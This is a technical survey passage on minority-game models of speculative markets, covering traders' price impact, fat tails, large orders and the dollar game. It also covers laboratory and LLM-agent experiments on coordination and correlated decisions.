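### Realistic prices near the critical point

Real market prices differ from a simple random walk in two well-known ways. Large price changes are much more common than a bell curve predicts (*fat tails*). Large changes also tend to follow one another, as do small ones (*volatility clustering*).

Without speculators, prices in the model follow a random walk. With speculators, both features can appear. In Challet and Marsili's simulations with 20 speculators per pattern and ε = 0.01, the chance of a price change larger than x fell roughly as x^(−2.8), so doubling x made such a change about seven times rarer. In real markets the exponent is about 3. With 200 speculators per pattern, the simulated exponent was 1.4, so extreme changes were far more common than in real markets.

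The model can also produce crashes. *Stylized facts of financial markets and market crashes in Minority Games* reports a simulation with 32 patterns, 320 producers and 9,600 speculators. Right after a crash, hardly any speculators traded, so the producers' patterns went unexploited. Speculators gradually returned, and their number fluctuated more and more. Eventually many of them entered at once and the price jumped, which drove them out again. The price was as likely to jump up as down.

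These effects depend on the size of the market. Challet and Marsili showed that in a very large market, price changes follow a bell curve unless ε is zero. In simulations with 70 speculators per pattern, the fat tails disappeared abruptly as the market grew.

They explained this by comparing two influences on the speculators' scores. The first is the shared reaction to A. A large price change shifts many scores at once, so many speculators may enter or leave together and cause another large change. The second is the steady push up or down that each score gets from the remaining predictability and the benchmark. The shared shocks can sustain themselves only if they outweigh this push, and they become relatively weaker as the market grows, so a market 10,000 times larger needs a benchmark about ten times closer to zero to show the same effects. Slow learning also removes the effects, because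 speculators then respond too smoothly to enter together.

Some physicists concluded that real markets operate near a critical point. In *From Minority Games to real markets*, Challet, Chessa and colleagues suggested measuring a market's distance from that point by how long its price changes take to look like a random walk. Speculators who come and go according to their profits might keep a market near the critical point, but Challet and Marsili left open why the exponent in real markets is so consistently close to 3, when in their model it varies along the critical line.

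### What happens when speculators allow for their impact

All the speculators in these models are price takers. According to *Stylized facts of financial markets and market crashes in Minority Games*, three things change when speculators allow for their impact, even approximately:

- The phase transition disappears.
- The market settles into one of a vast number of states, in which each speculator either always uses the same strategy or never trades.
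- The fat tails and the volatility clustering disappear.

The effect of price taking on a single speculator explains much of this. Suppose a speculator has one strategy that gains r per round on average against the other traders' choices alone. As shown earlier, a price taker's strategy looks worse the more it is used, so if the speculator trades in a share f of rounds, the score changes by r − f per round on average. If r lies between ε and 1 + ε, the speculator keeps entering and leaving the market, and the score's average change per round equals the benchmark ε when f = r − ε.

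For example, if r = 0.51 and ε = 0.01, the speculator trades half the time. Trading looks barely worthwhile from its score, but it loses 0.49 every time it trades. If it allowed fully for its impact, it would credit the unused strategy with −0.49 and stay out. It would then trade only if r were above 1.01, in which case it would trade every round.

Allowing for impact removes the part-time traders, whose entries and exits cause the swings in trading volume. Once every speculator has settled, A depends only on the current pattern. Because the model draws patterns at random, successive price changes are then independent, so volatility cannot cluster.

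It is less clear how many speculators must allow for their impact before the realistic statistics disappear. Challet and colleagues wrote that these statistics need a "large fraction" of price takers and vanish if "enough speculators" take their impact into account. Neither of the 2001 papers gives a number or shows simulations of mixed groups. In the standard game, even a small but finite share of agents with a positive impact correction seems to prevent the price takers' unpredictable phase. This does not settle the question for market versions, since fat tails might survive in a small market that has no sharp transition.

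De Martino and Marsili confirm in their review that the realistic behavior disappears when agents account for their impact but survives if agents forget old scores. This is only weak evidence that real traders neglect their impact, because models with quite different rules also produce fat tails and clustered volatility.

Impact also matters less to traders who trade less often. In *Colored minority games*, Marsili and Piai let each agent trade after only some of the patterns. The phase transition remained, and agents who traded rarely were more likely to freeze on one strategy. By their formula, when 32% of the agents who trade every round are frozen, so are 92% of those who trade one round in ten. The frequent traders therefore cause most of the volatility. *Diversity of scales makes an advantage* (2014) reports that agents with a smaller impact always do better. The average gain can even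 be positive when measured relative to the size of each agent's impact, although the group still loses in absolute terms.

### One large order

Investors who want to buy more than the market can absorb at once usually split the order into many small trades. Barato, Mastromatteo and colleagues (2011), in *Impact of meta-order in the Minority Game*, studied how such an order moves the price. They added a buyer who bought an amount h in each of T rounds, regardless of the pattern, and then left. The market had one producer per pattern, and the speculators were price takers who could choose not to trade. The logarithm of the price changed by A/P in each round.

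At first, the order raises the average of A by h. The speculators gradually detect the extra demand and sell into it, which brings the increase down to h/(1 + χ). When the buyer leaves, the speculators are still selling, so A becomes negative for a while and the price falls part of the way back. The lasting change in the logarithm of the price is

hT/[P(1 + χ)]

If the speculators did not respond, the change would be hT/P. Solving the model's equations shows how much of that change remains:

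| Speculators per pattern | Market | Share of the price change that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Predictable | 69% |
| 3 | Predictable | 21% |
| More than 4.15 | Unpredictable | None |

In the unpredictable phase, the price rises quickly at first and then levels off while the buyer is still buying. After the order ends, the price returns to where it started, but only if the order lasted long enough for the price to level off. A shorter order has a lasting effect on the price.

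Barato and colleagues ran simulations with 400 patterns and orders lasting 2,000 rounds, and averaged over 5,000 markets. The results agreed with the formula, but the estimates were noisy because the price took a long time to settle after the order ended.

Impact grows more slowly with order size in real markets than in the model. In the model, an order four times as large moves the price four times as far. Studies of real orders cited by Barato and colleagues found that impact grows as the size raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.8. At 0.5, an order four times as large moves the price twice as far. Real impact also rises fastest at the start of an order. As a result, the average price increase a buyer pays is about 60–70% of the final increase, compared with 50% for a long order in the model.

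Barato and colleagues blamed the rule that price changes are proportional to A. The model leaves out the queue of buyers and sellers at different prices that real orders meet. They expected a proportional rule to be more accurate over periods longer than a few days. The link between lasting impact and predictability does not depend on this rule in any obvious way, but they left testing the link in other models and in market data to later work.

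### Are markets minority games?

Buyers in a rising market belong to the majority and can still make money. Andersen and Sornette, in *The $-Game*, argued on these grounds that the minority game rewards the wrong thing. A trader who buys now profits only if the price rises afterwards, so they replaced the payoff −a(t)A(t) with

a(t)A(t + 1)

Under this rule, an agent gains by selling just before the price turns down, which usually means being in the minority, or by buying in the middle of a rise, which means being in the majority.

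They first tracked the wealth of ordinary minority-game agents. In a simulation with 501 agents, the agent with the best minority-game score did badly financially, while the one with the worst score did relatively well. They then let agents use the new payoff. When agents could buy or sell without limit, the price went to infinity or to zero within a few tens or hundreds of rounds. A "stubborn majority" kept buying, which pushed the price up and so rewarded buying. The market maker had to take the other side of every trade and paid for their gains. *Heuristics in experiments with infinitely large strategy spaces* (2020) contains a theorem that the dollar game's only Nash equilibria are everyone always buying and everyone always selling.

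When each agent could hold only one position at a time, the price had fat tails and clustered volatility, much like real prices. Minority games can also produce these statistics, but Andersen and Sornette did not accept this as proof that the games describe markets, because both relevant and irrelevant models can reproduce them.

One answer from physicists who worked on the minority game is that a trader cannot know A(t + 1) when it acts, so its expectations matter. De Martino and Marsili show that a trader who expects the last price change to reverse ranks its options by the minority payoff, while one who expects the trend to continue uses the majority payoff. Markets contain both kinds of trader, and the balance between them can shift. During a bubble, a market should look more like a majority game. De Martino and Marsili concede that a payoff for a single trade means little until the trader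 has both bought and sold, and they call the minority game "a rather crude approximation" in this respect.

In the dollar game, agents score a purchase as if they had sold in the next round, but they do not actually sell. In *Real payoffs and virtual trading in agent based market models*, Ferreira and Marsili made agents carry out the second trade. If all agents buy or sell together and then reverse their trades, A(t + 1) = −A(t), and the dollar payoff becomes exactly the minority payoff. Ferreira and Marsili also simulated two equal groups that traded in alternate rounds. In the original dollar game, successive values of A tended to have the same sign and agents froze on one strategy. When agents actually reversed their trades, successive values tended to have opposite signs, and agents switched strategies much as they do in the minority game.

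As with the impact correction, a detail that hardly matters for one trader changed the result for the whole group. But the test's design favors the minority game, because traders who must reverse their trades after one round create the price reversals that make the minority payoff correct. The test therefore shows little about investors who hold shares for months.

In *Inter-pattern speculation*, Challet took holding time into account. Suppose a trader decides to buy when the price is 100, but its own order and others push the price to 104 before the purchase goes through. It later decides to sell when the price is 114 but gets 111. The delay before buying costs it 4 and the delay before selling costs it 3, so it gains 7 instead of the 14 it would have gained without delays or impact.

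Challet identified the two costs as minority-game payoffs, because they shrink or even become gains when most other orders at that moment go the other way. The trader earns the 14 points by choosing the side that others take later, so this part is a delayed majority game. The minority part therefore outweighs the majority part for traders who buy and sell very often, and it matters less the longer they hold. Challet also objected that the dollar game leaves out the costs of impact and delay, yet includes the trader's own next order in the price change that determines the trader's payoff.

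He then built a model in which traders open and close positions when they recognize certain patterns. "Naive" traders misjudge the prices they would have received for trades they did not make, while "sophisticated" ones judge them correctly. Without producers, traders have nothing to gain, and all of them eventually stop trading. Naive traders take longer to stop, sometimes much longer, because they mistake the price swings they cause for opportunities. With producers, speculators reduce the predictability they exploit, as in the minority game.

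This similarity led Challet to reinterpret A in the older model as a measure of how far traders overuse or underuse an opportunity, with no direct role for the price. Traders compete for a limited amount of predictability, as people compete for space in El Farol. On this view, the criticism behind the dollar game applies to the minority game as a model of prices but not as a model of competition among speculators.

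In later models, the market determines which behavior is rewarded. In *Generalized minority games with adaptive trend-followers and contrarians*, the state of the market determines whether following or opposing the trend wins, and the model moves smoothly between the two regimes. *Induced Minority Dynamics in a Stock Market Model* starts from a delayed majority payoff but gives traders different price expectations and lets them stay out of the market when their expectations conflict with their strategies. Behavior like that of the minority game then emerges over a reasonable range of settings, without being built in.

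*Development of an agent-based speculation game* (2019) presents another game derived from the minority game, in which players make round-trip trades of varying size. It keeps the minority game's strategy tables, but random patterns can no longer replace the record of past prices, because players need the real one to find profitable opportunities.

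## Experiments with people and with language models

Theorists assume that agents are price takers and derive the consequences. Experimenters have since had people and language models play minority games and similar games about crowded roads and bars. Most of the experiments measured how well a group coordinated. One, in which players chose between two roads, directly varied whether the players' information allowed for their own effect on the outcome.

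### Own impact and joint impact

A player can misjudge its effect on the total in two ways. It can neglect its own impact, which is about 1/N of the total, or the *joint impact* of all the players who make the same decision for the same reasons, such as copies of one language model. If a fifth of the players are copies that always make the same choice, they control a fifth of the total, however large the group is.

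The volatility shows how the two costs differ. For coin-tossers, σ²/N is 1, because the products of different players' choices average to zero. If players pick each side equally often but their choices are correlated, those products average ρ, the mean correlation between two players' choices, so

σ²/N = 1 + (N − 1)ρ

The 1 is the loss from a player's own impact. The other term comes from deciding like the other players or, when ρ is negative, unlike them. With ρ = 0.1, each player loses 2 points per round in a group of 11 and 11 points in a group of 101, because the loss from similar decisions grows with the group while the loss from own impact stays the same.

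The impact correction η accounts only for an agent's own impact, because it takes everyone else's choices as given. If copies of the agent reason the same way, they will change their choices too, and the correction will be wrong for all of them.

### Minority games in the laboratory

Bottazzi and Devetag (2002), in *Coordination and self-organization in minority games*, found that groups of people did better on average than coin-tossers, whatever information they were given. In the design described by Bottazzi (2003) in *A Laboratory Experiment on the Minority Game*, each group of five played together for 100 rounds, and the experimenters varied how many past results players could see and how much they learned about the others' choices. Full information about the others did not significantly improve coordination. Showing players more than one past round seemed to improve it, according to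 Devetag (2007) in *Competition and Coordination in Experimental Minority Games*.

Many of the players tended to repeat their last choice, and their choices depended more on what they had done before than on which side had won. This habit could work like the small bonus for the strategy in use, letting people coordinate as if they allowed for their own impact without thinking about it.

Chmura and Pitz (2006), in *Successful strategies in repeated minority games*, presented the game as a choice between two equally good roads. Nine people played 100 rounds in each of 12 sessions. Players earned one point each time they took the less crowded road. In half of the sessions, they learned only whether they had won, while in the rest they also learned how many people had taken each road. The table gives the results in the measures used for the theory.

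| | Own result only | Own result and the split | Coin tossing | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ²/N | 0.86 | 0.49 | 1 | 0.11 |
| Rounds won per player, out of 100 | 36 to 38 | 38 to 43 | 36 | 44 |

Knowing the split made a clear difference, and in the best session σ²/N was only 0.20. A player also needs to know the split to allow for their own impact, since a loser who had switched alone would have won in a 6–3 round but not in a 5–4 round.

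The improvement does not show that the players allowed for their own impact, because they could also have used the split to guess how many others would switch. Fuller information did not clearly help the groups of five.

*Minority Game* (Chmura, Pitz and Schreckenberg, 2004), the longer account of the same experiment, measured how people responded to their last result. On a scale from −1 (changing roads only after a win) to +1 (changing only after a loss), players who knew just their own result averaged 0.11, and those who also knew how players had split between the roads averaged 0.56. Simulated players reproduced the overall results by learning only from the payoffs they had received, so they could not make the price taker's error. The simulation could not explain why the extra feedback helped, because its players ignored that feedback.

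Other experiments tried to observe people's rules more directly. In *Strategies and evolution in the minority game* (2014), participants submitted complete strategies and could test new ones against the strategies from the previous round. The strategies varied widely, but the groups did about as well as players choosing by coin toss. Strategies that survived a simulated evolutionary contest coordinated much better. In *The Minority Game Unpacked* (2014), Devetag, Pancotto and Brenner had teams play the game and concluded that simple learning from rewards describes the teams' decisions better than equilibrium play does. Kets cautions that it is still unclear which rules people use, since some may work well in a particular group without looking sensible to an experimenter.

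All these groups were small, so each person's choice was a significant part of the total. *The Interactive Minority Game* reduced each player's weight by having one person play online against 94 computer agents. Researchers can use this design to study how a person fares against known learning rules, but not how a crowd of people behaves.

### Two roads with different capacities

In *Commuters route choice behaviour* (2007), Selten, Chmura and colleagues studied a related game in which payoffs fell gradually as a road filled up. In each of 12 sessions, 18 people chose 200 times between a main road and a side road. The main road took 6 + 2n units of time with n drivers on it, and the side road took 12 + 3n. A trip earned 40 points minus the travel time. In equilibrium, 12 drivers take the main road and 6 take the side road, so everyone travels for 30 units and earns 10 points.

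In half of the sessions, drivers learned only their own travel time, and in the others they learned the times on both roads. A price taker would compare these two times. With 13 drivers on the main road and 5 on the side road, for example, the times are 32 and 27, but a main-road driver who had switched would have saved only 2 units instead of 5, because the switch would have raised the side-road time to 30.

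In every session, the mean number of drivers on the side road was within 0.2 of the equilibrium number, 6, but the number kept fluctuating to the end. Its standard deviation was 1.78 when drivers knew only their own time and 1.67 when they knew the times on both roads, a small but statistically significant difference. If all drivers had chosen at random with the probabilities of the symmetric equilibrium, the standard deviation would have been 1.98.

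Knowing the travel times on both roads reduced the fluctuations slightly, even though it can lead drivers into the price taker's error. Selten and colleagues suggest this is because drivers who know only their own time have to change roads now and then to find out about the other one. This benefit could hide some harm from price taking, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

In both treatments, people earned less if they changed roads more often. Chmura and Pitz report the same for 11 of their 12 minority-game sessions. However, their average number of road changes in each session is identical to the one Selten and colleagues list for a group twice as large. These averages agree with Selten and colleagues' other calculations, so the mistake is probably in Chmura and Pitz's paper.

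### Correcting the feedback for the player's own move

Helbing, Schönhof and Kern, in *Volatile Decision Dynamics*, repeated the route experiment with nine people and added feedback that accounted for each player's own impact. Each player earned 34 − 4n points on road 1 or 28 − 6n on road 2, where n is the number of people on that road. In equilibrium, six people take road 1, three take road 2 and everyone earns 10. The players did not know these formulas, or even that a road paid less when more people chose it.

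In treatment 1, players saw only their own payoff. In treatment 2, they also saw what the other road had paid. Treatment 3 replaced that figure with what the other road would have paid if the player had joined it. In equilibrium, the players saw these numbers:

| Player's road | Own payoff | Other road, as it stood (treatment 2) | Other road, if the player had joined it (treatment 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
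| Road 1 | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| Road 2 | 10 | 10 | 6 |

With the uncorrected figures, both roads look equally good, so nothing discourages a player from switching. With the corrected figures, players can see how much worse off switching would leave them. In the theory's terms, players in treatment 2 see the scores of a price taker (η = 0), and players in treatment 3 see those of an agent that fully accounts for its own impact (η = 1).

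The correction reduced switching and raised payoffs. Compared with treatment 1, the gain in average payoff was three times as large in treatment 3 as in treatment 2. The lowest earner in treatment 3 earned more than the highest earner in treatment 1. The same nine people played 500 rounds of each treatment in order, so practice could explain part of the improvement, but later sessions in which other players had only one treatment supported the same conclusion.

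This experiment is the clearest laboratory evidence that a group does worse when its members ignore their own impact. But the experimenters made the correction for the players, so the experiment does not show whether people would correct for their impact unaided. Each of the nine players also had a large effect on the payoffs, so the experiment does not test the theory's more surprising claim that the correction still matters when each agent's share of the total is tiny.

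The correction did not end the switching. Quiet periods alternated with bursts in which many players changed roads, often after one person had tried to do better than average. Corrected feedback cannot prevent this, because it accounts only for the player's own move. Suppose one person leaves road 1, which then has five people and pays 14, while road 2 has four and pays 4. Each person on road 2 learns from the corrected feedback that road 1 would have paid 10. That is correct if only one of them moves, but if all four do, road 1 pays −2.

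Another treatment dealt with this joint impact by advising only as many players to switch as equilibrium required and the rest to stay. It produced the least overreaction of any treatment, even though payoffs changed over time. About 92% of recommendations to stay were effective, but players were less likely to follow recommendations to switch, especially when the advice had proved unreliable.

De Martino and Marsili describe a model of drivers in a simulated city with 200 streets. Each driver has two possible routes and learns to prefer the less crowded one. Above about three drivers per street, traffic is evenly spread on average, so no route is reliably faster. Drivers who always take the route with the better score then keep switching, and traffic fluctuates more than if they had chosen at random. In a simplified version of the model, the transition occurs at 2.97 drivers per street,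 which is essentially the minority game's critical point expressed as agents per pattern (1/0.3374 = 2.96).

If drivers allow fully for the extra car they would add to the other route, each settles on one route and the day-to-day fluctuations disappear. Above the transition, even a slight allowance reduces the fluctuations sharply. When traffic is heavy, errors in what drivers know about unused routes can also help if they differ from driver to driver, because drivers then don't all react alike, which reduces their joint impact.

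### Language models at the bar

Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem*, placed 20 GPT-4o agents on a grid with a bar in the middle. The agents could move and talk to others nearby. Their instructions described the bar but gave them no task or payoff. The bar was uncomfortable when 12 or more agents were inside, and only agents inside could tell whether it was uncomfortable.

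In ten runs of 1,000 steps, attendance tended to settle slightly above 12. Agents responded to crowding: those inside chose to stay 76.5% of the time when the bar was comfortable and 42.4% when it was crowded. But they also formed groups before going in, and some wrote that they enjoyed the company despite the crowd. Because the experiment had no payoffs, it can't show whether the overcrowding came from a mistake about impact or a preference for being together, so it tests neither kind of neglect.

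In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026), three or four agents repeatedly decided whether to request one unit of a limited resource, over 43 runs. Agents that made a request won if the number of requests did not exceed the capacity, and agents that held back won if the number did exceed it. With four agents and a capacity of two, demand exceeded capacity in 72.5% of rounds for larger models and in 53.8% for smaller ones. If each agent had decided by tossing a coin, the expected figure would have been 31.25%, because three or four agents make a request in 5 of the 16 possible outcomes.

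Coin tossing keeps average demand equal to capacity, but it is not what selfish players would do here. Suppose each of the other three agents makes a request with probability p. Requesting wins if at most one of them does so, and holding back wins only if all three do. These chances are equal when

(1 − p)²(1 + 2p) = p³

which gives p ≈ 0.65. At that rate, demand exceeds capacity in about 57% of rounds, slightly more often than with the smaller models. Frequent overload is therefore not in itself a sign that agents misjudged their impact.

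The feedback in these runs contained the price taker's error. When exactly two of the four agents made a request, the other two were told that they should have done the same. But if either had, it would have been the third to make a request and would still have lost.

Mori and Johnson attribute much of the overload to similar reasoning among the agents. Their runs with three agents given the same personality description offer limited support for this. Overload ranged from 25% for cautious agents to 89% for optimists, but the correlations between the agents' choices were low. The optimists overloaded the system mainly because each made requests in nearly every round. Mori and Johnson note that their comparison of larger and smaller models also varied other things, including the personality descriptions. The study therefore cannot isolate the effects of an agent's own impact, the agents' joint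 impact or model size.

### Do different models decide alike?

Joint impact can matter even when the models aren't exact copies, if they make similar mistakes. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) asked seven models how they would trade in 64 market situations. They removed the part of each model's trading that responded to the gap between the price and the asset's true value, then compared what was left.

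If this remainder has variance v and an average correlation ρ between agents, the variance of the average over N agents is

(1 − ρ)v/N + ρv

The first term shrinks to zero as more agents join, but the second does not. In the experiment, v was 0.021 and ρv was 0.010, so even an unlimited number of such models would remove only about half of the variance.

The correlation was higher between more capable models, but whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference. The trend with capability is less certain than the reported statistics suggest, because the 21 pairs compared came from only seven models and so were not independent.

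Ross and colleagues then simulated a market in which one family of models replaced a growing share of random traders. The price followed the true value more closely as the models' share rose. But when every model received the same commentary, which wrongly claimed that the displayed value was 25–30% too high, the price error grew with the models' share, reaching five to seven times that of a market with only random traders.

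The simulated market was a test of joint impact. Its price responded to total orders divided by the number of agents, so one agent's effect shrank as the market grew, but the effect of a shared mistake did not. Unlike in a minority game, traders in this market do not lose simply by being in the majority. Agreement helped when the shared information was right and did harm when it was wrong.

### Copies of a stronger model

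In a minority game, agents do worse when they make the same choice as most others, even if their reasoning is good. Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026), in *Crowded at the Frontier*, asked how many agents can use a stronger model before it stops being an advantage. They cite an experiment by Ballestero and colleagues in which 16 models each played two-player games against a copy of itself. In games where players earned more by choosing differently, the copies made the same choice 27% of the time, compared with 4% for people.

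Chong and colleagues first derived a threshold for a large group, assuming that the weaker agents lean slightly towards one side after each pattern and that the stronger agents try to exploit this.

1. A weaker agent chooses the favored side with probability ½ + ε. If that side counts as +1, its average choice is (½ + ε) − (½ − ε) = 2ε.
2. A stronger agent chooses the opposite side with probability q. Its average choice is therefore −(2q − 1).
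3. If a share f of the agents are stronger, the average choice over the whole group is 2ε(1 − f) − (2q − 1)f.
4. While this is positive, the stronger agents tend to be in the minority. It reaches zero at

f* = 2ε/(2ε + 2q − 1)

The formula for f* does not include the group's size because f* depends on the stronger agents' joint impact, not on any one agent's. With the values estimated in the experiment, ε = 0.039 and q = 0.737, the threshold is 0.078/(0.078 + 0.474) ≈ 0.14. In a group of 1,000, 100 stronger agents would contribute about 47 votes against the favored side, fewer than the 70 that the weaker agents' lean would add to it. With 200 stronger agents, the figures would be 95 and 62, so the side that the stronger agents prefer would be the crowded one.

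Beyond the threshold, the stronger agents lose 0.47 points each per round on average if they herd, meaning that they all keep following the same rule. If they instead divide themselves between the two sides as well as possible, they still gain 2ε(1 − f)/f each, which is 0.31 when f = 0.2, but they would have to agree on who takes the losing side.

Chong and colleagues tested which happens by running games with 11 agents. The stronger agents used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at a low reasoning setting, and the weaker ones used the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. All agents saw the last three winning sides and their own recent choices and payoffs, but not which models the others used. They gained 1 point for each win and lost 1 for each loss. Each run lasted 100 rounds, and only the last 50 counted. The table gives the stronger agents' average payoff minus the weaker agents', next to the predictions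 for a group of this size.

| Stronger agents | Share f | Measured advantage | Prediction if they herd | Prediction if they share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | +0.11 | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| 2 | 0.18 | −0.02 | +0.02 | +0.23 |
| 3 | 0.27 | −0.04 | −0.06 | +0.21 |
| 6 | 0.55 | −0.33 | −0.30 | +0.36 |

A single stronger agent lost 0.13 points per round while the others lost 0.25, but this difference had a standard error of 0.13, so it could easily be due to chance. The difference disappeared with two or three stronger agents, and six stronger agents did clearly worse than the weaker ones.

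The two kinds of impact can be separated in the groups that used only one model. Eleven agents that choose by coin toss each lose 0.25 points per round on average, entirely because of their own impact. In a quarter of rounds, the other ten split evenly, so an agent loses whichever side it picks. Eleven Flash-Lite agents lost 0.26. Eleven Gemini 3.1 Pro agents lost 0.40, and the average correlation between their choices was 0.16. With that correlation, the formula for σ²/N gives 1 + 10 × 0.16 = 2.6, and the measured value was 2.59.

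Flash-Lite agents were also copies of one model, but their choices were almost uncorrelated, so running the same model is not enough to create a large joint impact. The copies must also respond to the same information in the same predictable way.

The experiment gives weaker evidence that the stronger agents were exploiting the crowd. Chong and colleagues calculated that the six stronger agents would have an advantage of −0.28 if they followed a shared rule that ignored the weaker agents, close to the measured −0.33. Six of 11 agents are a majority whenever they choose the same option. The stronger agents chose against the crowd's lean in 54% of cases, between the 50% expected from the shared rule and the 60% expected from the herding model. The crowd's lean was barely distinguishable from chance, so the predicted threshold could be anywhere from 0.07 to 0.25.

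The experiment used a single pair of models and one to three runs per condition, so it cannot show whether the loss depends on using a stronger model or would affect any six agents that share a predictable rule. Testing six copies of a middle-sized model would help to answer this. Each agent's own impact is also large in a group of 11. Adding agents while keeping each model's share of the group fixed would shrink it and leave the joint impact unchanged, but Chong and colleagues tested only one group size.

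### Private random numbers

If similar decisions cause the loss, randomness that differs from agent to agent should reduce it. Chong and colleagues tested this by showing each agent, in every round, a private random number between 0 and 1, which it could use or ignore.

The average correlation between stronger agents fell from 0.24 to 0.01 when there were two of them and from 0.25 to 0.09 when there were six, but hardly changed when there were three. The stronger agents did not regain their advantage. A lone stronger agent's advantage went from +0.11 to −0.04, and six stronger agents still did worse than the others by 0.24, though that last figure comes from a single run.

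The theory behind the threshold helps explain why a little randomness is not enough. Suppose each stronger agent replaces its choice with a coin toss in a share r of rounds. Its average choice shrinks from 2q − 1 to (1 − r)(2q − 1), which raises the threshold. To keep the stronger agents in the minority on average, r must exceed

1 − 2ε(1 − f)/[(2q − 1)f]

With the estimated values, stronger agents would randomize about 26% of their choices when two of the 11 agents are stronger, 56% when three are and 86% when six are. At 86%, a stronger agent would gain only about 0.06 points per round in a large group and would ignore its own reasoning most of the time. Randomizing 86% of choices when stronger agents are rare would waste their advantage.

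The agents' choices followed the random number only loosely. An agent using the number as a coin flip would have picked one side whenever it was below one half and the other side otherwise. The stronger agents' choices matched this rule 58% of the time and the weaker agents' choices 52%, compared with 50% by chance. The weaker agents mentioned the number in 88% of their explanations but seldom acted on it. Their group still coordinated better than before, with σ²/N falling from 1.00 to 0.67, but using the number as a coin flip cannot explain this improvement.
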